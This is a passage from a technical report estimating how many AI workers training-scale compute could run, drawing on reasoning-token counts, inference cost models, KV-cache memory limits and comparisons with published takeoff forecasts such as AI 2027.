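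Agent teams, in which several copies of a model work together, multiply tokens less predictably. If ten agents split a job into separate parts, the total number of tokens may hardly change, and a forecaster can count them as ten workers. If all ten work on the same part, they count as one worker with a higher running cost. Communication adds more tokens. Suppose each agent writes 50,000 tokens and reads a 2,000-token summary from each of the other nine. The team then processes 680,000 tokens, about 14 times as many as one agent alone. The reading grows roughly with the square of the team's size, so in a team of 100 it would take about four times as many tokens as the writing. These figures are only illustrative, and a team with a coordinator would need less reading.

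### Tokens per task

Harder tasks take more tokens, though how many more depends a good deal on the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives average output lengths alongside test scores for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Speciale, an experimental version of V3.2 that DeepSeek penalised less for length during RL.

| Test | Gemini 3.0 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.2 Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.9%, 8,000 tokens | 82.4%, 7,000 | 85.7%, 16,000 |
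| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 95.0%, 15,000 | 93.1%, 16,000 | 96.0%, 23,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 83.3%, 18,000 | 78.3%, 27,000 | 84.5%, 45,000 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 2708 rating, 22,000 | 2386 rating, 42,000 | 2701 rating, 77,000 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 writes six times as many tokens for a programming contest problem as for a science question. Speciale uses 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tokens as V3.2 and does better on every test, so V3.2's length penalty saves compute but lowers its scores. Gemini matches Speciale's programming rating with less than a third of the tokens, which shows that the problems don't require the 77,000 tokens Speciale uses. Gemini may not use less compute, though, since Google hasn't said how many parameters it uses per token.

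These problems are all self-contained. Work that involves searching the web or using software takes more tokens. On a set of search tasks, more than a fifth of DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts exceeded its 128,000-token limit. When DeepSeek added a method for continuing beyond the limit, the score on one of the tests rose from 51.4 to 67.6 percent.

Some of the difference in trace length between models has little to do with task difficulty. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* confirms that open-weight models generally write more tokens than closed ones for similar tasks. The Decoder's *Higher token consumption can reduce the efficiency of open reasoning models* puts the ratio at 1.5 to 4, and up to 10 on simple knowledge questions. A question about a single fact requires little reasoning, so the extra tokens must come mostly from a general tendency to write long traces.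 OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is an exception, with very short traces.

Developers increasingly control how long their models reason. *DeepSeek-V4* describes three modes, from no written reasoning to maximum effort, which DeepSeek created by applying different length penalties during RL. DeepSeek-V4 also comes in two sizes. With a larger thinking budget, the smaller model does about as well as the larger one on reasoning tests, but it still does worse on the most complex agent tasks. The smaller model has 13 billion active parameters and the larger has 49 billion, so the smaller one can generate 3.8 times as many tokens with the same compute.

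Two OpenAI models show the same dependence on the task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which was released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train, so the square-root rule would predict three times as many active parameters, but it has only 1.4 times as many. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service work with software tools, the smaller model gained more from each extra token. The larger model is therefore likely to be cheaper to run on hard tasks, even though each token costs more.

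### Trends over time

The number of tokens needed for a given task has been falling. The clearest measurement is on FrontierMath, where it fell from 43 million to 5 million in eight months of 2025. In *The Cost Of Intelligence Isn’t Going Up, Your Expectations Are* (May 2026), Fabisevich pointed to a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort beat GPT-5.4 at maximum effort with far fewer tokens. That is one developer's reading of one chart, but it is consistent with Ruiloba Portilla, who grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that newer ones generally scored higher for the same number of tokens. More training compute also reduces the number of tokens needed. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with 1e25 FLOP needed 111,000 tokens to score 70 percent, while models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million.

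The number of tokens that models can use productively has been rising. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the token budget at which scores peaked grew over time on most tests, though scores eventually levelled off in every period. The gain per extra token showed no consistent trend.

Those plateaus may partly reflect how people run the tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a score can stop improving because more thinking doesn't help, or because the test's rules give the model no way to use more. Forecasters therefore learn little from a single score at a single budget about how much compute an AI worker needs. They need to know the lowest number of tokens at which the model does the job reliably, which few benchmarks report.

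### A lasting cost or a temporary one

The researcher Toby Ord has argued that long traces are a recurring cost. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, RL mostly helps by teaching models to use longer outputs productively, so a developer has to pay for those outputs to get the benefit. The developer pays for training once and can spread that expense over all users, but pays for a new trace each time the model is used.

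Ord also thinks RL gives poor returns on its own. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much thinking raised the score on AIME from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, it would take roughly 10,000 times as much RL to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that RL doesn't seem to fit more steps into each forward pass. But it doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and the slopes were estimated from a handful of points. RL methods have also improved. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one.

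Developers can lower the cost of a given task by training models to be concise, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, or by keeping reasoning that the model would otherwise have to repeat. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace was deleted when a new message arrived, which would have forced a model to work through the whole problem again after each use of a tool. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its reasoning between tool uses, and DeepSeek-V4 keeps it throughout a long task. Savings like these are easy to make, but each can be made only once.

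Models could also do more of the work without writing anything. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that the problems models can solve within a single forward pass seemed to be getting harder at an exponential rate, so some tasks that once needed a long trace may soon need a short one or none. This trend doesn't appear to come from RL and may depend on larger models. If so, the extra compute per token would offset part of the saving from using fewer tokens. A model 10 times larger would have to finish in a tenth of the tokens to break even.

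The two sides partly address different questions. Ord is mainly concerned with the hardest tasks that models can do at any given time, which may always need long traces because each new model makes still longer tasks possible. Epoch AI is concerned with how the cost of a task changes after models can first do it. In its example, a piece of software work costs $50,000 when AI can first do it, $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after, if the fastest cost reductions hold. Some of that decline comes from falling chip prices and cheaper tokens, so the number of tokens would fall more slowly than the cost.

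When AI can first do a job, the number of AI workers is likely to be far below an estimate based on cost per token alone, perhaps by a factor of 100 if the job needs reasoning traces as long as those in the example. The number could then grow several-fold a year on the same chips. A takeoff forecast would therefore have too many AI workers at the start if it fixed the number of tokens per task at today's level for easy work, and too few later on if it fixed it at the level for newly possible work.

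Chips haven't so far sat idle as tasks have become cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 analysis in which demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Some of that demand comes from new users and some from longer tasks, but both use compute that could otherwise run additional AI workers.

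## Memory, long contexts and the price of a token

Two models that need the same number of FLOP per token can cost very different amounts to run. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and when a model writes text, the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic.

### Why chips are inefficient at writing

Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can perform about 1e15 FLOP per second and read about 3.3e12 bytes per second from memory. To write one token with a dense model, the chip has to read all N parameters, which commonly take up two bytes each, and perform about 2N FLOP. That is about one FLOP per byte, but the chip could perform about 300 in the time it takes to read a byte. If it worked on a single answer, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

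Operators avoid this by batching, which means running many users' requests together. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to one token from every request. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for one step with b requests as

max(p·N/B, 2·N·b/F)

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the memory bandwidth (the bytes a chip can read per second) and F is the chip's FLOP/s. Reading takes p·N/B, arithmetic takes 2·N·b/F, and the slower of the two sets the pace. They are equal when b = pF/(2B), or about 300 requests on an H100. Up to that size, an extra request costs almost nothing. Beyond it, every answer slows down and no token gets cheaper.

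In training, and when a model reads a prompt, the chip has whole texts to work on and can apply each parameter to thousands of tokens at once. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful work, is therefore higher than when the model writes. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50 percent for training and 1 percent for writing. Erdil's estimate for writing is higher. In his model, a well-run server reaches about 17 percent with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and short texts, compared with 50 percent or more for reading prompts. He concludes that utilisation at practical speeds is three to five times lower for writing than for reading.

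The worker counts in earlier sections are based on the assumption that a training cluster is as efficient at generating text as it is at training. The table shows how lower utilisation changes the results for Chinchilla's cluster and for the 424,000 tasks in Davidson's spreadsheet.

| Utilisation when writing | Tokens Chinchilla's cluster could write | Davidson's tasks in parallel |
|---|---|---|
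| Same as in training | 4.2 trillion | 424,000 |
| 3 times lower | 1.4 trillion | 141,000 |
| 5 times lower | 840 billion | 85,000 |
| 50 times lower | 84 billion | 8,500 |

If utilisation is three times lower, the cluster can generate only as many tokens as the model was trained on. If utilisation falls by the same factor at every model size, the cost exponent does not change.

Sparse models need bigger batches because different requests use different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, but that a large batch may need to read nearly all 671 billion from memory. Arithmetic then takes as long as reading memory at about 5,500 requests instead of 300. An operator with few users would lose much of what sparsity saves, though a developer running millions of AI workers could easily fill the batches.

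### Speed, cost and model size

An operator can speed up each answer by spreading the model over more chips, since each chip then has fewer parameters to read. But the chips must combine their results several times in every layer, and this takes longer with more chips. Past some number, adding chips makes the model slower. Erdil's full model accounts for arithmetic, memory reads, network traffic and network delays, then finds the number of chips and the batch size that give the lowest cost per token at each speed.

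In a simplified version, the shortest possible time per token is proportional to

layers^(2/3) × N^(1/3)

Among the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers grew roughly as N^(1/4). Substituting this gives a shortest time per token that grows as N^(1/6 + 1/3), or N^(1/2), so a dense model with 100 times as many parameters has a top speed 10 times lower. Measurements that Erdil cites for Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The shortest times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and scaling up from the smallest model predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

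Erdil estimates that, with 8-bit parameters and H100s at $2 an hour, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $0.27 per million tokens at 107 tokens per second for each user. The 405-billion-parameter model costs $1.31 at 61 tokens per second. The larger model has 5.8 times as many parameters and costs 4.9 times as much per token, but it is also slower.

His method gives a lower bound on the cost of running the larger model as fast as the smaller one. He chose each model's operating point to maximise speed^k/cost, where k describes how much customers value speed and is at least 3. No other operating point gives a higher value, so running the larger model at 107 tokens per second must cost at least (107/61)^3, or 5.4, times as much as running it at 61. That is about $7 per million tokens, 26 times the cost of the smaller model. Under the square-root rule, a model 5.8 times larger uses 33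 times as much training compute. The cost exponent is then about 0.45 if the larger model can run more slowly, but at least 0.93 if it has to match the smaller model's speed.

Holding speed fixed therefore raises the exponent above 0.5. The effect is large here because 107 tokens per second is near the larger model's limit, which Erdil puts at 122. Well below the limit, cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters and the exponent returns to 0.5.

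Davidson's 10 tokens per second is slow by this standard. If top speed keeps falling with the square root of size, a dense model on H100s could have up to about 60 trillion parameters and still run at that speed. The square-root rule associates that size with 4e29 FLOP of training. At 100 tokens per second, the limit is about 600 billion parameters and 4e25 FLOP, less than a tenth of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

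Newer hardware has moved these limits. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, raising the speed from 59 to 98 tokens per second per user increases the cost per million tokens from $0.81 to $2.23 on Nvidia's H200 chips. On the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 closely linked newer chips, the cost rises only from $0.18 to $0.28.

EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports 848 tokens per second for a single agent on the same type of rack, up from 596 about a month earlier. Erdil's limit for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s was 215. V4.1-Flash uses fewer than half as many parameters per token as V3, so hardware accounts for only part of the gain. A forecast needs an exponent above 0.5 mainly if its AI workers have to write quickly, for instance because AI research consists of long chains of steps that depend on earlier ones.

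### Long contexts

A model's context is all the text it has read or written so far in a task. Full attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one, takes about

4 × layers × width × context length

Attention adds FLOP per token on top of 2N, in proportion to context length. For example, Mistral Large 2 is a dense model with 123 billion parameters. Its number of layers times its width is about 1.08 million, calculated from the memory use Erdil gives. Attention therefore takes 4.3e6 FLOP for each token of context, while 2N is 2.46e11. The two are equal at a context of about 57,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the model needs 2.8 times as many FLOP per token as 2N alone.

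Memory raises the cost much more. The server stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, this cache takes 360 kilobytes per token, or 36 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens, and the chips have to read all of it to generate the next token. Batching doesn't help, because each request has its own cache. Erdil calculates that reading the cache alone would cost about $6 per million tokens. All the arithmetic, including attention, would cost about 38 cents at the chips' peak speed. A cost estimate for long contexts therefore needs to include memory reads as well as the attention term in the FLOP count.

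At a fixed context length, attention lowers the cost exponent. N is roughly proportional to layers × width², so if the number of layers grows as N^(1/4), layers × width grows as N^(5/8). Attention's cost per token is proportional to layers × width, so under the square-root rule, a cost made up entirely of attention would grow as C^0.31. But contexts have been getting longer. If their length grew as C^0.19, the exponent would return to 0.5, and faster growth would push it higher.

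### Cheaper ways to serve a model

Developers have greatly reduced the memory and compute that attention needs. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of the cache that takes about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral Large 2's, but needs about four times as much attention arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes sparse attention, in which a lightweight component scores all the earlier tokens and the model attends only to those with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V4* adds compression, which merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens before the selection. At a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent as much compute per token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much cache, even though it has more active parameters.

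*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a main cache of only 890 bytes per token, partly because several layers share entries. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the compute per output token by a quarter, if low-precision operations count for less. For models like this, 2N is again a fair approximation of compute per token at almost any length. But N now has two values, since the model uses 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token.

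Lower precision reduces the cost of a token because numbers stored in fewer bits take less time to read. In Erdil's model, storing the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama in 8 bits instead of 16 cuts the cost from $0.70 to $0.37 per million tokens, and 4 bits cuts it to $0.23. Speed also rises, from 83 to 122 tokens per second. The FLOP count is the same at all three precisions. Rounding can reduce a model's accuracy, though DeepSeek found only a marginal loss when it trained V4.1-Flash to work with a 4-bit cache.

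Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each read of the parameters. A small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, much as it would read a prompt. It keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The acceptance rule ensures that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If the small model proposes five tokens and each has an 80 percent chance of acceptance, a step yields on average

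(1 − 0.8^5)/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens

Erdil estimates that this roughly doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter Llama at the same cost per token. It also raises the FLOP count, because the large model processes five tokens for every 3.4 it produces. *DSpark* (2026) presents a version that estimates each proposal's chance of acceptance and skips the unlikely ones. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) writes in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, an article on DeepSeek's serving software, that this version lets DeepSeek's live service handle 6 percent more tokens than checking five every time.

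Prompt caching keeps the KV cache after a request ends, so the model doesn't have to process the same text again. This matters most for agents, because each step's request includes a growing history. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, caching reduces the total it processes from 2.55 million tokens to the 100,000 new ones. In the coding sessions replayed for SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, most of each request comes from the cache. Bu reports that DeepSeek keeps caches for three days for agents and seven days for chatbots.

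Ordinary software engineering also affects the price of a token. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that overlapping communication with arithmetic in the expert layers made them 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong baseline. SemiAnalysis found that engineers made DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of its release, without changing the model's FLOP per token. The software had barely worked at first, so that gain does not indicate how much faster the model could still become.

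### A check against DeepSeek's servers

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's published serving figures for V3 and R1 from one day in February 2025. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. A server could read 73,700 prompt tokens per second or write 14,800. Since 56.3 percent of the prompt tokens came from the cache, it processed only about 32,200 per second when reading, 2.2 times as many as it wrote.

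At 7.4e10 FLOP per token, writing used 1.4e14 FLOP/s per chip, about 7 percent of the peak for 8-bit arithmetic. Actual use was higher, because this figure leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute in these models. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a similar ratio from an independent test on H100s, with 52,300 tokens per second for reading and 22,300 for writing. That puts writing at about 10 percent of peak. The 1 percent figure therefore looks too low for a large, well-run service.

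AI workers have to process input as well as generate output. DeepSeek's users sent 608 billion prompt tokens that day and received 168 billion output tokens. The servers averaged about 8,600 output tokens per second each, enough for 107 workers per chip at 10 tokens per second per worker. If the servers had only generated output, and had done so as efficiently as they processed prompts, each chip could have supported 403 workers. For a hypothetical cluster that trains DeepSeek-V3 in four months, the same correction lowers the count from 444,000 workers to about 118,000, assuming that training is as efficient as processing prompts.

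This 3.8-fold reduction is within Erdil's range, but its cause is partly different because it includes time spent on prompts. The reduction also depends on the kind of work. The average context was only about 5,000 tokens, and agents with much longer histories would have cost more to run on these models. Newer totals are harder to use. Bu reports that one DeepSeek cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day with V4.1-Flash, but most of those tokens may be cached, so the total can't be converted into a number of workers.

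### Why list prices mislead

If DeepSeek had charged R1's list prices for every token that day, its revenue would have been about 6.5 times the cost of the chips. LMSYS estimated that generating a million tokens cost $0.20, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price. A forecaster who treated the price as the cost would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of about five.

Prices also vary for the same computation. Franzen (2026), in a VentureBeat article on the launch of V4.1-Flash, lists off-peak prices per million tokens of $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. All three double at peak hours. Output costs four times as much as new input although it uses only twice as many active parameters, as one would expect if its utilisation is lower. New input costs 50 times as much as cached input, so an agent's average price per token depends mainly on how much of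 its input is in the cache.

*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compares 31 companies that sell access to V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. Their output prices ranged from $0.18 to at least $1.00 per million tokens in October 2026, reflecting differences in speed, precision, hardware and margins. Bu puts DeepSeek's own revenue from the model at $38 per chip-hour at off-peak prices, 19 times the $2 rental that Erdil assumes for an H100. DeepSeek's chips may cost more than $2 an hour, but the gap is too wide for the price to be a useful estimate of cost. Measured tokens per second per chip, at a stated context length and speed per user, give a much better estimate.

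## How much projected worker counts depend on the rule

If runtime compute grows in proportion to training compute and each worker uses a fixed number of tokens per second, the number of workers grows as C^(1−a). The table shows the result for a 10,000-fold rise in training compute.

| Cost exponent (a) | Rise in FLOP per token | Rise in number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16-fold | 631-fold |
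| 0.45 | 63-fold | 158-fold |
| 0.5 (square-root rule) | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.578 | 205-fold | 49-fold |
| 0.7 | 631-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 10,000-fold | none |

Recent estimates of the exponent for compute-optimal text models range from about 0.45 to 0.58, and the final worker count changes by a factor of about three over that range. The other rows describe periods of deepening overtraining (0.3) or a shortage of text (0.7 to 1). Neither is likely to last through a 10,000-fold rise in training compute, so the 40-fold gap in worker counts between 0.3 and 0.7 is closer to an outer bound on the uncertainty than a fair measure of it.

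### Whether runtime compute keeps up

Runtime compute may not grow as fast as C. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs must therefore be using a growing share of the world's chips or lasting longer.

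Counting FLOP/s also ignores memory limits, so Epoch AI built an index that compares chips on memory and on communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In November 2026, Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

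The two figures differ by a factor of 1.8 after one year. If training compute grows fivefold, the cost exponent would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.15 to raise the number of workers by the same factor.

Epoch AI's earlier *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) helps explain how such a gap arises. It estimates how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Arithmetic is the main limit on processing prompts, and memory access is the main limit on generating answers, so a server can save time by processing one batch's prompts while it generates another batch's answers. The whole cycle then takes the total arithmetic time or the total memory time, whichever is longer.

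Real servers fall short of this ideal. Epoch AI fitted its formula to 111 measured runs of the previous Kimi model and found that chips reached about 65 percent of peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of peak memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. It estimated that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its compute 3.4-fold. It expected the slower of the two to limit growth in the long run, so agentic capacity would not be able to outgrow compute indefinitely.

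Dividing the yearly growth in capacity by 5^a gives the yearly growth in the number of workers that run the newest and largest model.

| Yearly growth in runtime capacity | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (in step with training) | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4.6-fold (agentic capacity) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 3.4-fold (May 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
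| 2.6-fold (8-bit compute) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Under the square-root rule, the number of workers doubles every year by the agentic measure and hardly grows by the FLOP measure. The choice of measure therefore makes more difference than the choice between exponents of 0.5 and 0.3. The lower rows can't hold for long because training compute can't keep outgrowing the stock of chips, but many takeoff forecasts cover only a few years.

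### A count for one training run

A training run of 1e27 FLOP (about twice the estimate for Grok 4) that lasts 1e7 seconds (about four months) needs a cluster that delivers 1e20 FLOP/s. A dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have 2.9 trillion parameters and need 5.8e12 FLOP to generate each token. If the cluster ran the model as efficiently as it trained it, it could run 1.7 million workers at 10 tokens per second each.

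This count needs three corrections: for the size of the model, for how efficiently chips run it, and for the tokens a worker uses.

The correction for size divides the size the rule predicts by the actual active size. This ratio reflects both overtraining and sparsity, so neither is counted twice.

The amount of available text limits how much smaller a model can be than the rule predicts. Because C = 6ND, a model with m times fewer active parameters than predicted must train on m times as many tokens, and at 1e27 FLOP the rule already calls for 58 trillion. GLM-5 trained on 28.5 trillion. With one pass over that much text, a 1e27 FLOP model would have twice as many active parameters as the rule predicts. With four passes, it would have half as many. Matching DeepSeek-V3, which is 4.5 times smaller than predicted, would take 260 trillion tokens. A forecaster who assumes that models with much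 bigger training budgets will be as sparse and overtrained as today's is also assuming that synthetic or heavily repeated text works well.

For efficiency, Erdil's estimates and DeepSeek's server figures suggest that running a model is two to five times less efficient than training it.

There is little evidence on tokens per worker. *Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, cites a test of AI research tasks in which agents used about 499,000 output tokens and 29 million input tokens in each eight-hour run, or 17 output tokens and about 1,000 input tokens per second. The agents' work was not necessarily worth eight hours of an expert's time. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's staff used around 1 million output tokens per employee per day, and that the $300 daily allowance of some Apple engineers would buy about 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7. Over an eight-hour day, those are 35 and 174 tokens per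 second. These figures cover people who use AI alongside their own work, so an AI that replaced the person might need more. The low case below uses 1,000 tokens per second, a hundred times the original 10, to allow for reasoning traces.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active size, compared with the rule | 2 times larger | 2 times smaller | 4.5 times smaller |
| Efficiency, compared with training | 5 times lower | 4 times lower | 2 times lower |
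| Tokens per second per worker | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Number of workers | 1,700 | 87,000 | 3.9 million |

The high count is about 2,250 times the low one. Changing one assumption at a time from the middle case separates the effects.

| Assumption changed | Range of the count |
|---|---|
| Tokens per worker | 8,700 to 870,000 |
| Active size | 22,000 to 195,000 |
| Efficiency | 69,000 to 173,000 |

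The number of tokens per worker affects the counts most, by a wide margin. The table leaves out reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning took half of the training compute, the counts would rise 1.4-fold if the ratio of tokens to parameters were fixed, or twofold if the amount of text were fixed.

The cost exponent doesn't affect these counts, because the table sets the active size directly. It does affect projections beyond this run. If training compute grew another 10,000-fold and runtime compute grew by the same factor, the middle count would reach 8.7 million under the square-root rule, 14 million with an exponent of 0.45, and 4.2 million with an exponent of 0.578. Training compute would have to grow by a factor of nearly 10^16 before this range of exponents affected the count as much as the hundredfold uncertainty about tokens does.

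Context length could matter almost as much as tokens per worker. By Epoch AI's estimate, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate 500 million, 40 times fewer. In this estimate, the chips process all the input from scratch for each request, so caching would narrow the gap for agents whose history changes little between steps.

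### How recent forecasts get their counts

Several recent forecasts avoid the square-root rule by counting AI workers that run on existing models. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They estimated the number of chips from these shipments and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Running day and night, agents based on today's best models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, the same chips would supply the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

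These are counts of hours, and an agent may get more or less done in an hour than a person. Li and Bye note that agents work faster but that the quality of their work varies.

Holding the model fixed while the chips are being built amounts to assuming a cost exponent of zero. That is reasonable for estimating what today's AI could do on future hardware, but takeoff forecasts are about future AI. If training compute grows fivefold a year for two years, it rises 25-fold, and the worker count for the newest models changes as follows.

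| Cost exponent | Rise in FLOP per token | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (today's models) | none | 140 to 700 million |
| 0.3 | 2.6-fold | 53 to 270 million |
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 28 to 140 million |
| 0.7 | 9.5-fold | 15 to 74 million |

The square-root rule reduces the projected number of workers by a factor of five. The choice between a top model and DeepSeek V4 Pro changes the count before that reduction by a factor of 11 to 57, so knowing which model is good enough for the work matters more.

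01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) gives estimates with a similar spread. It assumes each digital employee uses the equivalent of 100 output tokens per second for a 160-hour month. The same monthly spending would support 5.2 million employees running Claude Opus 4.6, at $25 per million tokens, or about 310 million running DeepSeek V3.2, at $0.42. 01.me considers the cheaper model not capable enough and settles on 5 to 9 million. A second method, based on the number of chips, gives about 6.8 million. It assumes that an eight-chip server generates 1,500 tokens per second after allowing for idle time. DeepSeek's own servers generated nearly ten times as many in early 2025, so this count looks low for well-run services with similar models.

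caseymilkweed instead starts from completed work. In a study of software tasks by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, API usage worth about $80 did the equivalent of 13 hours of human labour. That is about $6 an hour, or half the price of renting an H100. The 4 million H100-equivalents in place at the end of 2024 could then do the work of 8 million people, less than 1 percent of the world's knowledge workers. This method counts tokens and failed steps automatically, which is a real advantage. It also covers only tasks that the models could already do, and it treats API prices as costs.

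By this method, one worker needs half an H100, or about 5e14 FLOP/s at peak, which is 70 times the figure in Davidson's task spreadsheet. caseymilkweed expects the cost of a given capability to fall tenfold a year, which would raise the count from about 1 percent of knowledge workers in 2025 to 100 percent in 2027. The projection accounts for the falling cost of existing capabilities, but not for the running cost of the larger models that new capabilities may need.

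Some forecasters apply the rule directly. A comment under *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and China* assumes that Claude Mythos 5 used four times as much pretraining compute as Claude Opus 4, and infers that Opus 4 is half the size, provided that the two are equally sparse. The commenter points out that Opus 4's input tokens also cost half as much, but this agreement is weak support because the training budgets are guesses and prices include margins.

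### The AI 2027 forecast with other exponents

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, does project the size of a future model. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects a training run of 2e28 FLOP by early 2027, about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute, and "naively" predicts about 10 trillion active parameters. Dean doesn't name the square-root rule, but the rule gives 12.9 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

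Dean then works out the number of copies from memory. The calculation uses an imagined inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second:

- Stored in 4 bits each, the parameters take up 5 terabytes.
- Setting aside 1.8 terabytes for other uses leaves 11 terabytes for KV caches.
- That is enough for 440 copies with an average context of 20,000 tokens, or 25 gigabytes each.
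- Each step reads 16 terabytes, so every copy writes 45 tokens per second.

A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies. If the model were instead spread over groups of ten chips, with only ten requests per group, the same chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The forecast for early 2027 lies between these extremes, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. This would use 6 percent of the leading company's compute.

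The calculation leaves out the chips' arithmetic speed, which is the tighter limit. Producing that many tokens with 10 trillion active parameters takes 1.4e21 FLOP/s. The forecast assigns 400,000 H100-equivalents to the work, and they can do about 8e20 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. The chips would have to do 4-bit arithmetic at 86 percent of their peak speed, or the model would need fewer active parameters than Dean assumes.

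The next table repeats the calculation for 1,000 chips with other cost exponents, starting from the model size that Dean's figures imply for GPT-4 (about 316 billion active parameters). The cache stays at 25 gigabytes per copy and the speed at 45 tokens per second.

| Cost exponent | Active parameters | Copies that memory allows | Copies that 8-bit arithmetic allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 trillion | 590,000 | 880,000 |
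| 0.5 | 10 trillion | 440,000 | 220,000 |
| 0.7 | 40 trillion | 240,000 | 56,000 |

If memory were the only limit, a 16-fold difference in model size would change the worker count only 2.5-fold, because caches take up most of the memory. When arithmetic is also a limit, the lower of the two limits sets the count, which falls about tenfold, from 590,000 to 56,000. Larger models usually have larger caches too, which would widen that range.

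Dean also has the best model shrink to 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027, while further training roughly doubles its total training compute. The square-root rule alone would make the model 1.4 times as large. Better algorithms and distillation therefore have to bring it down to one-seventh of the size the rule predicts. That is a bigger change than lowering the exponent from 0.5 to 0.3 would make.

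Later models are harder to recompute this way. A forecaster using the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* would first have to convert effective compute to physical compute. Tadepalli's model of a software-driven intelligence explosion doesn't require a worker count, and the rule affects it only through the choice between the in-step and square-root readings.

### From workers to research speed

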